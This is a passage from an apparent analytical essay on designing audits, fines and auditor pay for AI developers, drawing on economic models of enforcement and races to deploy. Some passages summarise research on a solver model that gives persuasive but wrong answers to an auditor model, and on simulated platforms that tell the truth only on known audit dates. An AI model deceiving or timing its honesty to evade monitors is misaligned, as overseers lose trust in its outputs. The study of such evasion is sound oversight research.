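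Actual enforcement has often been far from this extreme. Polinsky and Shavell report that the US tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995 and usually charged a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, so a person who underpaid by a dollar could expect to lose about two cents. They also cite an estimate that corporate fines averaged 33% of the harm caused, not counting restitution, civil penalties or private lawsuits. These figures are decades old, but Polinsky and Shavell's conclusion that many fines could rise while enforcement costs fell doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

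### Fining the unsafe act instead of the disaster

The formula gives almost the same audit rate for catastrophic harm as for diffuse harm, even though the disaster has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. This is because the fine is for skipping a safety step, which firms do often and auditors can detect without a disaster happening.

Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. A regulator can fine the company $10 million if the tank ruptures, or $1 million for using the tank at all. The two fines deter equally well if the company can pay either, but a company worth $2 million can pay only the second.

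The gap is much wider in the AI example. A developer that skips the step has a 76% chance of being audited, and an audit has a 50% chance of detecting the violation. The developer therefore has a 38% chance of paying $100 million, for an expected loss of $38 million. A fine collected only after the disaster would have to be $380 billion to create the same expected loss, but the firm is worth $20 billion.

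A fine for the act, like a corrective tax, depends on an estimate of the expected harm, and it applies only to conduct that the standard covers. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a factory scrubber, which removes pollution from exhaust gas. An inspector can easily see that the scrubber is there but may not be able to tell how well the factory cleans it, in which case the factory has too little reason to clean it. Similarly, an auditor might confirm that a developer has installed a filter for dangerous requests but miss that nobody has updated it since the model changed.

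### Where the assumptions fail

The audit-rate formula assumes that firms are risk-neutral, that they can pay the fine, and that the average harm adequately measures what society loses. These assumptions are reasonable for diffuse harm from a large company. If a company has millions of users, the total harm to them is fairly predictable each year, and a $100 million fine won't ruin the company.

Risk neutrality is the least worrying of the three assumptions. If managers dislike risk, a rare, very large fine burdens them more than frequent small fines with the same average cost, so Polinsky and Shavell recommend smaller fines and more frequent audits. Some firms may seek risk, especially those close to bankruptcy, which have little left to lose. Becker shows that people who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, which also favours more audits.

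A firm's ability to pay matters more. A start-up worth $50 million could release a modified version of someone else's powerful model. Even if the regulator audits it every year and takes everything it has after a bad finding, with a 50% chance of detection the expected fine is only $25 million, so the start-up would skip a $30 million precaution. For individuals who cannot pay, Polinsky and Shavell would add imprisonment once the fine has reached its maximum. For a firm, the closest equivalent is probably an order not to release the model, which works however little money the firm has.

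Relying on average harm is the weakest assumption when the harm is catastrophic. The $50 million rests on a guess about the probability of disaster. If the true probability is ten times higher, the best policy under the formula is to audit every firm at every opportunity, and if it is ten times lower, the best policy is no audits. Whether to audit at all therefore depends on a number that nobody can measure. The average also ignores the difference between a steady yearly loss, which a society could absorb indefinitely, and a disaster from which it might never recover. It would be reasonable to pay more than the average to avoid such a disaster.

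Systemic harm causes a different problem for the formula, because H depends on what more than one firm does. Suppose two firms cause $100 million of harm if both skip a precaution and none if only one does. If firm B takes the precaution, firm A can skip it without causing harm, and the regulator has no reason to audit A. If B skips it, A's choice determines whether the $100 million of harm occurs. The right audit rate for A therefore depends on what B does. The detection rate for an audit of A alone may also be close to zero, and if auditors never find the violation, no fine can deter it.

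### When the auditor decides whether to look

So far we have assumed that the regulator chooses an audit rate and keeps to it. Keeping to it is hard, because if the threat of audits makes every firm comply, each audit finds nothing, and an auditor with other work will be tempted to skip some. Firms may then notice that nobody is checking. Economists call this problem the inspection game.

In this game, the firm decides whether to skip the precaution and the auditor decides whether to audit, without either seeing the other's choice. Let R be what the auditor gains by catching a violation, which might be a bonus, a share of the fine, professional credit or the satisfaction of preventing harm. Let v be the share of firms that violate the rule. An audit is worth the auditor's while when v × d × R exceeds its cost, k. If violations are more common than that, the auditor audits more and firms become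 careful. If they are less common, the auditor stops and firms become careless. The two sides balance when

a = (c − L) / (dF) and v = k / (dR)

The auditor audits just often enough to make firms indifferent between complying and violating, and firms violate just often enough to make the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing. In the table, each firm would save $30 million by skipping the step, nobody sues, an audit costs $5 million, and the detection rate is 50%.

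| Auditor's gain from catching a violation (R) | Fine (F) | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $100m | 60% | 20% |
| $50m | $200m | 30% | 20% |
| $20m | $100m | 60% | 50% |
| $8m | $100m | 0% | 100% |
| $8m | $200m | 0% | 100% |

Doubling the fine halves the audit rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. Firms fear each audit more, so the auditor can audit less often. Reducing violations requires making audits cheaper or more accurate, or increasing what the auditor gains from finding a problem.

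The harm to outsiders, H, appears in neither equation, so it affects the result only if the auditor cares about it. In the first row, the auditor values a catch at the full $50 million of expected harm, and one firm in five still violates the rule. An auditor who gains only $8 million from a catch never audits, because even if every firm were violating, an audit would be worth $4 million to the auditor on average and cost $5 million. This is a particular danger when harm is diffuse, because no victim thanks the auditor for a catch or complains about a miss. If the auditor kept the fine, it would gain $100 million from a catch and violations would fall to 10%, but it would also profit from false accusations.

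*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game to train AI systems. One model, the solver, writes an answer and may have an incentive to make it persuasive but wrong. Another model, the auditor, decides whether to check it. The auditor also incurs a penalty for checking an answer that turns out to be fine. In the basic version, where audits never miss, an auditor that gains 50 from a catch and loses 5 per audit keeps the solver honest 90% of the time. Adding a penalty of 20 for each unnecessary check reduces this to 64%, because the auditor becomes less willing to check. Regulators who punish auditors for false alarms might see a similar effect.

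Agarwal and colleagues also show that the balance is generally unstable, so two parties that adjust gradually may not settle there. To address this, they use another program to keep adjusting the rewards and hold the pair near the best outcome, where the solver is honest and the auditor rarely has to check. In programming tests with a small language model, this reduced invented answers by as much as 52% compared with the best alternative training method. This is useful evidence that the incentives work as the theory predicts in software, but a government can't revise its fines every few minutes, and companies learn differently from models.

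### Announcing the audit rate

A regulator can solve much of the problem by committing to an audit rate and keeping to it. In the example with a $100 million fine, if the regulator commits to auditing 61% of firms whatever it expects to find, every firm expects to lose $30.5 million by skipping a $30 million precaution, so every firm complies. The audits cost about $3 million per firm, almost the same as without the commitment, when 20% of firms violated the rule. A law that requires audits at fixed intervals is one way to make the commitment believable, because the auditor cannot cancel audits when recent ones have found nothing.

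*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that fail to remove personal data's influence from their AI models. Privacy laws in the EU and China let people demand that a company delete their personal data, but a model trained on that data can retain its influence after the company deletes it from storage. Removing that influence, called machine unlearning, makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it badly, and the people concerned cannot tell if it does. An auditor can run statistical tests on the model, but each test costs money and might miss the problem.

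The auditor in this model cares about both thorough deletion and its own finances, meaning fines collected minus the cost of testing. If it doesn't disclose how much testing it will do, extra tests can't influence the company, so the auditor considers only its finances and does no testing when the expected fine won't cover the cost. If it discloses the intensity of its testing first, it takes the company's response into account. Disclosure is provably more cost-effective, and in the paper's simulations both the auditor and the company did better with it.

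In the undisclosed version, the auditor may also test less as more people ask for deletion. Complying becomes more burdensome, so the company does it less thoroughly and its violations become easier to detect. Testing less saves the auditor money, but the people who asked for deletion get less protection. The practical savings are uncertain because the model assumes that the auditor knows a good deal about the company's system and can use the most powerful test available. In the model, extra audits and larger fines both have diminishing effects, because each further improvement in deletion causes a larger loss of accuracy.

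### Random audits

Regulators often rely on what firms report about themselves. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that regulators should generally check such reports at random. Checking every suspicious report is wasteful when a high enough chance of a check would keep firms honest.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) develops the idea for settings such as welfare claims, where governments have begun to use AI to look for fraud. The regulator announces in advance how likely it is to audit each kind of report. Suppose an honest claim is worth 1, an inflated claim is worth 2, and the penalty for inflating is 4. Auditing a quarter of the high claims removes the incentive to inflate, because an inflated claim is then worth 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1 on average, the same as an honest one. The regulator doesn't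 need to audit low claims, since nobody gains by making one falsely.

The same reasoning could apply to developers that classify their own systems. Suppose declaring a system low-risk lets a developer avoid a $30 million precaution, and a developer that does so falsely expects to lose $50 million if audited. To deter false declarations, the regulator has to audit just over 60% of the low-risk declarations and none of the high-risk ones. If a third of developers declare low risk, the overall audit rate is only about 20%. Honest low-risk developers bear most of the inconvenience, which is a reason to keep these audits short.

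Das and colleagues find that larger penalties and cheaper audits can only help the regulator and society, even if the people being audited coordinate on the worst possible response. In the inspection game, by contrast, a larger fine left violations unchanged. The results differ because a regulator that has committed to an audit rate keeps auditing after the fine goes up, whereas an auditor who decides case by case responds by auditing less.

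### Audits for firms with a bad record

Spreading audits evenly isn't always best, even among identical firms. Suppose 100 firms would each save $30 million by skipping a step, the fine for skipping it is $50 million, and the regulator can afford 30 audits. If every firm faces a 30% chance of an audit, the expected fine is only $15 million, and none of them complies. If the regulator announces that it will draw all 30 audits from a list of 49 named firms, each firm on the list faces a 61% chance of an audit. Its expected fine then slightly exceeds $30 million, so it complies. Polinsky and Shavell credit this point to Henrik Lando and Shavell, with the example of auditing only taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters. A regulator of AI would presumably name the firms that could do the most harm.

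A regulator can also choose which firms to audit based on their past conduct. Winston Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, tried to explain why firms often obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. He argued that a regulator could inspect firms with a bad record more often and let them earn their way back to lighter treatment. Firms then have a reason to avoid violations beyond the fine itself, because a violation could also bring closer inspection.

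Suppose audits always find violations, but the law caps the fine at $20 million and the precaution costs $30 million a year. Even if the regulator audited every firm every year, none would comply. Now suppose the regulator audits each firm on an ordinary list with a 10% probability each year and moves those it catches to a watch list, where it audits them every year. After each clean audit, a firm on the watch list has a one-in-five chance of returning to the ordinary list. If the firm values next year's money at 90% of this year's, it will comply while on the watch list, because the chance of getting off is worth more than the extra $10 million a year it spends on complying. Once back on the ordinary list, it violates the rule again. Over time it complies in about one year out of three, and the regulator audits it in about 40% of years.

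One year in three is better than never, but it means tolerating violations in the other two. That may be acceptable for a company that sends misleading messages to its customers, but it clearly isn't for a developer that could cause a catastrophe. A regulator overseeing such a developer would do better to seek a higher cap on fines or the power to stop a release.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a platform that reports a safety measure at regular intervals under rules resembling the EU's. One audit policy starts with infrequent checks, then audits every later report once a check finds a suspicious gap. When the platform always overstated its results by the same amount, this policy left half as much misreporting unaudited as evenly spaced audits did. But it took longer to catch the first false report,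 because its initial checks were further apart.

The policy failed against a platform that knew the audit dates and told the truth only then, because the auditor never found a reason to escalate. Random dates were no better when the auditor published them in advance. When the auditor kept them secret, simple attempts to cheat failed in every run. A regulator can therefore announce how often it will audit, which is what deters firms, and keep the dates secret.

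Some cheating also got past frequent audits. In one simulation, the platform based its reports on a much smaller sample, which widened the margin of error enough to cover the same overstatement. A rule requiring a minimum sample size caught this at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest small platform with few cases to report. The simulated platforms follow fixed scripts rather than maximising profits, so the results identify weaknesses in audit schedules but do not show how often real companies would exploit them.

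## How should auditors be rewarded when others bear the harm?

In the inspection game, firms break the rules less often when the auditor gains more from catching them, and the harm to outsiders changes nothing unless the auditor cares about it. A government that wants careful audits therefore has to reward them. It could pay a bounty for each unsafe firm an auditor catches, but Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that bounties are self-defeating. They propose paying auditors for every company they audit and taking the money back when they miss something. They also ask how this policy should change when a disaster hurts people outside the company that caused it. Their argument is a mathematical model, without data from real auditors.

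### The race and the dilemma zone

The companies in the model race to be first with a new AI capability, a setup taken from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). A company that skips safety precautions moves s times as fast as a safe one, but has only a probability p of avoiding a disaster that would wipe out its gains. The table shows what a company expects to earn per step of the race against one rival when s = 1.5, p = 0.4 and the prize is worth 100 per step, the values Bova et al. use in their main examples. It leaves out the cost of precautions and the income earned during the race, both small next to the prize.

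| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Company is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Two safe companies have an equal chance of winning, so each expects 50. Two unsafe companies finish 1.5 times as fast but keep their gains only 40% of the time, so each expects 0.4 × 1.5 × 50 = 30. An unsafe company racing a safe one wins the prize and expects 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60, while the safe one gets nothing. Each company therefore does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both took them.

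The general rule follows from the same payoffs. Two safe companies together earn more than two unsafe ones when ps is below 1, or p < 1/s. A company that has no idea what its rival will do adds up its payoffs against both kinds of rival. In units of the prize, safety earns 1/2 + 0 and recklessness earns ps + ps/2, so safety wins only when p < 1/(3s). Companies in the model don't do this sum. They copy competitors who earn more, but the same condition determines whether safe or unsafe behaviour spreads more easily. (Both published versions of *Both eyes open* print the two inequalities the wrong way round. Han and colleagues give them correctly, in terms of the risk of disaster.)

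With s = 1.5, companies as a group are better off with safety when the risk of disaster is above 33%, but they choose it only when the risk is above 78%. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, which is where regulation helps. Above 78%, the risk alone is enough to make companies choose safety. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk, so forcing companies to be safe is overregulation.

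These thresholds are based on a measure of social welfare that includes only the companies' own earnings, so the 33% figure is too high whenever people outside the race bear part of the harm.

With more than two competitors, the dilemma zone grows and the range in which companies choose safety by themselves disappears, because one reckless company is enough to beat all the careful ones. Han and colleagues find that when the prize is far off, companies prefer steady income to speed and can be more cautious than is good for them as a group, so less monitoring would raise welfare. The argument for audits is therefore strongest when companies believe that the prize is close.

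### Two ways to pay an auditor

Bova et al. add 50 auditors to a market of 50 companies. The government requires every company to have an auditor, but it can't tell good auditors from bad ones. It first announces how it will pay auditors. Each auditor then decides whether to become high-quality by paying for the tools and staff needed to examine the newest systems. Companies see their auditors' choices before deciding how to behave. In the main examples, a high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and makes it slow down to half the speed of a safe one, while a low-quality auditor catches none.

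A company can always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only when it sees that its auditor is high-quality. Auditors and companies usually copy peers who earn more and occasionally try something at random. The model calculates how much time the market spends in each combination of behaviours in the long run.

Let r_h be what a high-quality auditor earns per company before any government payment, and r_l what a low-quality auditor earns. Bova et al. set r_h = −1 and r_l = 0, because good audits cost more and companies may pay more to an auditor they expect to be lenient. If the units are millions of dollars, a high-quality auditor loses $1 million per company. Let p_h and p_l be the two auditors' detection rates, and g the government's payment per company.

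Under Adversarial Incentives, an auditor receives a payment g for each unsafe company it catches. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, called this scheme Bounty Incentives. Under Vigilant Incentives, an auditor receives g for every company it audits, but loses the payment for any unsafe company it misses. The next table gives the auditor's profit per company, in millions of dollars, when g is $1.2 million.

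| How companies behave | Adversarial, high-quality auditor | Adversarial, low-quality auditor | Vigilant, high-quality auditor | Vigilant, low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is high-quality | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because in the dilemma zone companies learn to adjust to their auditor. A high-quality auditor then has only safe companies to examine and never earns a bounty. A low-quality auditor faces unsafe companies and doesn't catch them, but it hasn't spent anything either. An auditor that thinks ahead compares these two outcomes and chooses high quality only if

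r_h > r_l + g × p_l

This can't happen, because r_h is below r_l. Raising the bounty doesn't help. With a bounty of $5 million, a high-quality auditor would make a profit of $2 million while companies were unsafe, but would lose $1 million per company once they noticed and became safe. The auditor would then cut its spending, and the companies would go back to skipping precautions. In the paper's simulations, no auditor invests in high quality in the long run, and companies behave as they would without any auditors.

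Vigilant Incentives change the comparison because the payment doesn't depend on finding anything. A high-quality auditor earns r_h + g from its safe companies. A low-quality auditor faces unsafe companies and keeps its payment with probability p_l² (the detection rate is squared, as it would be if the auditor had to catch both companies in a race to keep the money). High quality pays when

r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l²

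or

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

If low-quality auditors catch no unsafe companies, the payment only has to exceed the $1 million that a good audit loses. If they catch half of unsafe companies, it has to exceed $1.33 million. A payment of $1.2 million works only if they catch fewer than about 41%. This makes sense because better audits add little when low-quality auditors already catch most problems.

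Vigilant Incentives don't make every auditor high-quality. When companies are safe regardless of who audits them, a low-quality auditor earns $1.20 million and a high-quality one only $0.20 million, so some auditors become complacent. Companies eventually notice, unsafe behaviour returns, and the auditors have a reason to improve again. The market is safe much more of the time than it is under bounties, but it keeps moving between safe and unsafe states.

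Both results depend on companies seeing the quality of their auditor before they act. In the inspection game, where neither side sees the other's choice, a bounty keeps some auditors working because some companies always risk not complying. Bounties might therefore be partly justified if auditor quality were kept secret. But companies work closely with their auditors for months and would probably learn how much the auditors can detect.

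Bova et al. also tested mixtures of the two incentives. Good audits disappeared when a fifth of the money came as bounties, but a tenth did little damage. Judging by the table, this is probably because the guaranteed part of the payment has to cover the cost of a good audit, rather than because a small bounty does harm in itself. If 20% of the $1.2 million payment comes as bounties, the auditor is guaranteed only $0.96 million, just short of the $1 million it needs. At 10%, it is guaranteed $1.08 million. A government that paid $1.5 million, with a fifth as a bounty, would still guarantee $1.2 million.

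The paper also objects to bounties because an auditor with nothing to find may invent or exaggerate violations, especially when the companies are being careful. A reputation system can create a bounty by accident if auditors win their next contract because they are known for exposing companies.

### How much to pay and how much to detect

In this model, larger payments and better detection don't always improve welfare, because overregulation reduces it. Bova et al. find that welfare jumps once the payment passes $1 million, as high-quality auditors begin to enter the market. If the payment is much larger, auditors keep investing even where the risk of disaster is low and companies stay unsafe regardless of who audits them. The auditors then slow down companies whose speed is worth the risk.

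The detection rate also has a best level. At 60% detection, the threshold above which companies choose safety moves close to the one society wants. Calculated from the paper's payoffs with s = 1.5, the companies' threshold falls from 78% to roughly 40%, compared with 33% for society. At much higher detection rates, companies choose safety even where taking the risk would be better for society.

As with fines, the punishment has to be harsher when auditors catch fewer offenders. The paper discusses barring offenders from the market but suggests that governments are unlikely to do this to a powerful company. It favors a slowdown that leaves the offender some chance of catching up, except after truly reckless conduct.

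### Adding harm to outsiders

So far, we have assumed that a disaster hurts only the company that caused it. Bova et al. also consider two other cases. Under collective risk, a disaster hurts every company in the market, for example because the government responds by restricting the whole industry. Under external harm, it hurts people outside the market.

Collective risk differs because it gives companies their own reason to be careful. A simplified calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows this. Suppose that a disaster at either company ruins both. Two unsafe companies then escape only if neither has a disaster, so their chance of escaping is p² instead of p. At s = 1.5, the companies as a group prefer safety when the risk exceeds about 18% instead of 33%, and each company chooses it when the risk exceeds about 71% instead of 78%. The dilemma zone is wider, but companies are also a little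 easier to push into safety, which agrees with what Bova et al. report. Han and colleagues found that sharing setbacks among competitors left the thresholds of a short race unchanged, so the result depends on how a model combines the disasters.

External harm has no such effect on the companies. Suppose that a disaster also costs outsiders x times the prize. Two unsafe companies win the prize s times as fast, with probability p, and impose the loss with probability 1 − p. Society is indifferent between safe and unsafe companies when

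s(p − (1 − p)x) = 1

Solving this for the risk of disaster gives

1 − p = (1 − 1/s) / (1 + x)

At s = 1.5, society prefers safety when the risk is above 33% if x = 0, 28% if x = 0.2, and 6% if x = 5. In all three cases, the companies choose safety only when the risk is above 78%, because x doesn't appear in their payoffs. The table shows society's gain when two unsafe companies become safe, as a multiple of the prize. A negative number is society's loss from overregulation.

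| Risk of disaster | No external harm | x = 0.2 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.43 | −0.41 | −0.05 |
| 20% | −0.20 | −0.14 | 1.30 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.04 | 2.20 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 4.90 |

An external loss equal to a fifth of the prize makes successful deterrence more valuable and mistaken deterrence slightly less harmful. When the loss is five times the prize, deterrence is almost never a mistake unless the risk is very small.

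In the paper's calculations, audits are significantly better for welfare when the external harm is 20% of society's benefit from having the new capability as soon as possible. That benefit may be much larger than the companies' prize, so the 20% isn't directly comparable with x = 0.2.

| | Collective risk | External harm |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Audits are much more likely to help overall | Audits help significantly more at 20% of the benefits |
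| Overregulation | Occurs in fewer cases | Stops being an important concern once the harm is large |
| Payment to auditors | Modest, as before | Larger payments become justifiable |
| Detection | About 60%, as before | Higher rates become justifiable |
| Penalties on negligent auditors | No special case for them | Perhaps justified when the harm is large |

In one example, Bova et al. suppose that large language models carry a risk of disaster of around 50%, mainly through misinformation, and that skipping precautions makes developers about four times as fast. Society then prefers precautions only if the risk is above 75%, so they conclude that audits would mostly cause overregulation. But most of the harm from misinformation falls on people other than the developer. If this external loss equals half the prize, the threshold drops to 50%, and if it is any larger, society would want the precautions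 in the typical case.

Even if companies make voluntary agreements with each other, the government still has to set the standard, because the companies have no reason to cover harm to outsiders. Such agreements can help companies escape a race that hurts all of them, and the paper suggests that auditors could enforce the agreements.

The government may not be able to get the higher detection rates that external harm justifies. With the payoffs in Bova et al., getting companies to act safely at a 6% risk of disaster would take a detection rate of about 75%. Bova et al. say it isn't clear whether governments can shape the detection rate, and that if auditors don't know how to find a problem, paying them more may not help.

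### When missed failures stay hidden

The paper treats external harm as a single amount, so the recommended payment would be the same whether an external loss of 20% consisted of a thousand wrongful arrests, a slight decline in the reliability of the news or a small chance of a pandemic. The type of harm affects the recommendation in at least two ways.

The model's disasters are gambles, whereas diffuse harm is closer to a steady cost. Suppose an unsafe product is certain to succeed commercially but costs outsiders 40% of the prize. At s = 1.5, the extra speed from skipping precautions is worth it to society only if outsiders lose less than a third of the prize, so society would want the precautions. A regulator who looked only at the probability of disaster would see no risk and leave the company alone.

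The more serious problem is that Vigilant Incentives work only if the government learns that the auditor missed something. Bova et al. say that governments have to monitor AI incidents for this purpose, but the basic model assumes that every missed failure comes to light. The following extension is an inference from their payoffs rather than a result in the paper. Let q be the probability that a missed failure comes to light. A low-quality auditor then loses its payment with probability q(1 − p_l²), so high quality pays only when

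g > (r_l − r_h) / (q(1 − p_l²))

The table assumes, as before, that a good audit loses $1 million and that low-quality auditors catch nobody. The probabilities are illustrations, not estimates.

| Type of harm | How a missed failure might come to light | Probability (q) | Minimum payment per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Victims complain, and an investigator traces the harm | 80% | $1.25 million |
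| Diffuse | A researcher happens to measure the effect | 5% | $20 million |
| Catastrophic | The disaster happens | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Systemic | Nobody can trace the harm to one company | Close to 0 | No payment is enough |

Taking the money back therefore works well for local harm, where victims do much of the government's monitoring for free, but poorly for diffuse and catastrophic harm, which companies have the least reason to prevent.

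Delay makes the problem worse. If a missed failure takes ten years to surface and the auditor values next year's money at 90% of this year's, losing the payment then matters about a third as much to the auditor as losing it now, so the payment has to be almost three times as large. The auditor may also have closed by then. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) finds a related effect in a model where an AI agent that seeks approval competes for users with one that audits its own actions for harm. Users notice a pattern only after enough separate complaints have accumulated. Even when the self-auditing agent shares the community's values and wins the competition, the community can be stuck with harms that appear only after everyone has adopted it. The model is an allegory and uses no data, but it illustrates why waiting for visible harm is a poor check on an auditor.

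A government could raise q by auditing some companies a second time. If it re-examined a quarter of them and found 60% of the failures that the first auditor had missed, q would be 15%, and the payment would have to be at least $6.7 million per company. It would be cheaper to leave the payment at $1.2 million and fine the auditor about $5.5 million for each missed failure, which would have the same effect. The government would rarely have to collect the fine.

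Bova et al. test penalties for auditors whose negligence allows a disaster. High enough penalties eliminate low-quality auditing except where the risk is very low. Bova et al. also suggest that these penalties could be smaller than those for AI companies, since an auditor doesn't stand to win the prize. But auditors, too, can't pay more than they are worth. If an audit firm is worth $50 million and a missed failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to disaster, the expected penalty is at most $5,000, which won't persuade anyone to spend an extra $1 million on an audit. Penalties for catastrophic risk therefore have to apply when a second audit finds the missed failure, before a disaster happens. They also have to spare competent auditors who were unlucky, because Bova et al. warn that if high-quality auditors feared large fines, nobody might take the work.

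The model also leaves out bribery. In the table of company payoffs, a company facing a safe rival gains 10 units by skipping precautions. If each unit is also a million dollars, the company could offer its auditor several times the government's $1.2 million for a clean report and still come out ahead. Bova et al. acknowledge that company rewards might outweigh the government's, and hope that having many independent auditors would make collusion harder.

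### A few large companies, or a government regulator

Fifty companies is a high estimate for the number building the most capable AI systems. When Bova et al. reduce it to about ten, Vigilant Incentives still lower risk, but less effectively. Company behaviour becomes noisier, so more auditors invest where the risk is low and fewer invest in the dilemma zone, where society needs them. Bova et al. conclude that auditing may then not be enough to protect society from large companies' systems. Reducing the number of auditors to ten has no effect, but the model doesn't include competition between auditors, which they expect would make a concentrated audit market perform worse.

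It is unclear how much to trust the result for a small market. In the model, the number of companies affects only how they learn from each other, not how easily they can collude or influence the government. A handful of large developers may also plan ahead instead of copying whoever earned most. If they do, the formula for g is a better guide than the simulations.

The model also assumes that every company faces equally good auditors. If one country requires serious audits and another doesn't, a safe company can end up racing an unsafe rival that nobody inspects, and its expected earnings in the table are then zero. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that wide participation in audits can discourage companies from harming society by cutting corners for a short-term advantage.

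Bova et al. compare private auditors with a government regulator that inspects every company itself and also catches 60% of the unsafe ones. Unlike private auditors, the regulator eliminates unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone. But it also keeps punishing companies when the risk is low, and Bova et al. find that this overregulation makes the regulator much worse overall than private auditors when the government is unsure of the risk. Private auditors do better because they stop investing where they can't deter companies, and the companies go back to moving fast.

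This advantage probably becomes a weakness when outsiders bear the harm. If x = 5 and s = 1.5, society wants companies to be safe when the risk exceeds 6%, but auditors who detect 60% of unsafe companies can change companies' behaviour only when the risk exceeds roughly 40%. Between those levels, high-quality auditors lose money, because the companies they audit stay unsafe and the auditors miss some of them. They therefore withdraw, even though society would benefit from catching some unsafe companies. A regulator that kept inspecting would still slow down the 60% of unsafe companies it caught. On the payoffs above, private auditors would stay only if the payment exceeded about $2.8 million per company (the $1 million loss divided by 0.36, the square of the detection rate). The paper's preference for private auditors is therefore safest to follow where the harm stays within the industry.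 Even there, the paper describes private auditors and government monitoring as complements, because the auditors also need to be checked.

### Can users or journalists keep auditors honest?

Several later models add people who might reward good oversight without the government's help. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, AI developers and self-interested regulators, which can include private audit firms. Without rewards, a regulator always does better by shirking, however severe the punishment for unsafe developers, because doing its job takes resources and earns it nothing extra.

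*Trust AI Regulation?* finds that rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers produces some safe development and user trust, provided that AI isn't too risky for users. But the incentive, like a bounty, weakens as developers become safer. Suppose that everyone uses AI, regulating properly costs 1, punishing a developer costs 0.5 and each catch earns a reward of 3. If half the developers are unsafe, the regulator gains 0.5 × 2.5 − 1 = 0.25 by regulating properly. If all of them are safe, it loses 1. Agarwal and colleagues cite the 2024 auditing paper for this general pattern, which they call declining incentives for vigilance.

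The other solution in *Trust AI Regulation?* is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. If the regulator earns 4 whenever a user adopts, it gains 4 − 1 = 3 by doing its job even when every developer is safe. Like the payment in *Vigilant Incentives*, this rewards the regulator for being careful rather than for finding problems. The paper finds that this leads to safe development if regulating isn't too expensive.

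The mechanism depends on users being harmed themselves. In the model, ε is the share of the benefit that a user still gets from an unsafe system. When the harm is purely external, ε is 1. For example, a police force benefits equally from a face-recognition tool whether or not it endangers strangers. A user who always bought would then do better than one who checked the regulator's record. The version of the model with conditional trust doesn't include users who always buy, so it can't show them taking over.

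The source of the regulator's payoff of 4 is also a concern. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), in which language models play user, developer and regulator, gives taxes on AI sales as an example. Funding from sales taxes would give a regulator a reason to keep customers confident, but no reason to worry about people who will never be customers.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal repeatedly with the same developer and decide how often to pay to check its AI. The model has three possible outcomes, in which AI is unsafe and unused, unsafe and widely used, or safe and widely used. The last occurs when the penalty for unsafe systems exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is cheap enough for users to do it at least occasionally. When the harm falls entirely on others, users gain nothing from paying to check, so safety depends on the penalty.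 In the model, developers incur that penalty even if nobody discovers the violation.

Journalists can reach people who aren't customers. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators. If commentators always report the facts about developers, users can rely on them, and developers behave safely even without a regulator. Reporting on regulators works about as well as telling users the regulators' reputations directly, except when regulation is very expensive and users still benefit from unsafe AI, conditions that fit external harm quite well.

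Commentators don't always report the facts, because investigating costs them money. In the model, investigating is worthwhile only if enough users follow their advice and if the gain from being right and the embarrassment of being wrong are large enough. When both are small, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. Suppose that all users follow the commentators, that a commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong half the time, and that a correct recommendation earns 1 while a wrong one loses 1. Investigating then raises the expected payoff from 0 to 1, so it is worthwhile at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5. A wrongful arrest is probably cheap to investigate, because the victim can tell the story. A small decline in the accuracy of millions of people's information would cost far more to establish, and the commentator's audience would have no purchase to reconsider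 after learning of it.

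## What do other industries show about auditors chosen by the firms they audit?

An auditor hired by a company depends on it for the next contract. Whether this leads to lenient audits depends partly on who bears the harm. Suppose a strict auditor would make an AI developer take a $30 million precaution, and a lenient one wouldn't notice that it was missing. If the developer's customers are at risk, they may pay more for a product the strict auditor has approved. If they would pay $40 million more in total, the developer earns more by hiring the strict auditor. If the harm falls on outsiders, customers pay nothing extra, and the developer saves $30 million by hiring the lenient one. Strict auditors then lose business, even if most auditors would rather be honest.

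Sometimes the customer prefers leniency too. A car owner pays for an emissions test, but the exhaust harms everyone nearby. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that owners who can choose their inspector choose a lenient one and often stop using a testing station that fails their car. Stations that could sell the owner other services were also more likely to pass cars that exceeded the emissions limit.

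People with money at stake can't always keep auditors strict. Investors in the energy company Enron needed accurate accounts, but its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from the company and feared losing a lucrative client. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Outsiders are in a worse position than investors, who can at least sell their shares.

### The Gujarat experiment

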